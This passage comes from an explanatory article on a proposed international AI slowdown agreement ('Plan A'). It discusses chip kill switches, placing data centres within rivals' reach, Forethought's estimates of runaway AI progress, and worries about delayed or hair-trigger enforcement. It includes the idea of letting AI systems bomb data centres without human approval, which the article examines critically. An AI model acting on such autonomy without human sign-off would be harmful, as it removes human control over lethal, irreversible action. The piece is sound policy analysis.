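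The post argues from the 50 per cent figure that a full shutdown is worse than Plan A, because if the agreement is likely to fail anyway, the parties should use the time to develop AI carefully. This is persuasive for a shutdown that leaves the chips in place, since the race would resume within weeks of a collapse. It is less persuasive if the parties have dismantled the chips and factories, because they would then have years after a collapse to negotiate again.

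Friedman argues more generally that monitoring can show whether a state has kept a promise, but does not give the state a reason to stay in the agreement as its leaders, its technology and the balance of power change. He thinks Plan A gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to accept. If he is right, 50 per cent may be too optimistic even for an agreement that inspectors can verify well.

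### Destroying the chips if the deal fails

Plan A would let computing power keep growing during the slowdown, partly because chips are easier to guard than algorithms. This growth would make things more dangerous if the agreement broke down, since everyone would return to the race with far more chips. To make the growth reversible, rivals would hold kill switches for each other's new chips, or owners would put the chips where the rival could destroy them, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

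In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. The United States couldn't defend a site in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck the equipment before leaving, and China could do the same in Canada. Both would then fall back on smaller reserves of chips, whose relative sizes reflect the balance before the deal. Putting the sites so close to the rival is meant to make fighting over them pointless.

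In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the research organisation Forethought doubts that this would work. It is sympathetic to the plan as a whole, but calculates that total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes a runaway burst of AI progress about five times faster. At that rate, such a burst would be about 25 times faster than today by 2033 and about 600 times faster by 2040. A burst that would take a year today would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

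At that speed, even a few days' delay in detecting the violation or destroying the chips could be too long. The violator might already have disabled the kill switches, flown in troops to defend the buildings, or copied its new models to another site. Enforcement would be even harder with more than two leading powers. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centres within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

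Forethought's greatest concern is that the injured state might not act. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return. It would also lose ground, because Forethought estimates that in 2040 China would have roughly half of America's computing power under the plan but only a tenth in the reserves. To prevent a quick recovery, both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robot-run industry, which by then might be most of the physical economy. A leader who could join the race instead would be under enormous pressure to do so.

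Friedman worries instead that somebody would act too readily. If data centres are valuable and easy for a rival to destroy, either side may be tempted to strike first in a crisis or after a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable partly because each side expects to have enough weapons left after a first strike to retaliate.

The two criticisms are hard to answer together. Forethought suggests that governments could eventually let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval as soon as they detected a violation. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm would then trigger an attack. In the example of 200 sites, inspectors make 24,000 checks in ten years. To keep the chance of a mistaken attack over that period below 1 per cent, the error rate would have to be about one in 2.4 million, which is about 12,000 times lower than the 0.5 per cent assumed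 in the example.

Forethought would rather start by banning new chips and chip factories, and let capability grow slowly through better algorithms. The parties could add chips later if that proved safer, but would find it very hard to give up chips they had already built. However, inspectors would have to work harder to keep those algorithms from covert projects.

Dismantling chips at the start of an agreement would avoid the need to destroy them in a crisis. Inspectors could watch the work over several months and check serial numbers against the register, and a mistake would result in lost equipment rather than a conflict. But the parties would lose the use of those chips from the first day, even if the agreement would have held anyway.
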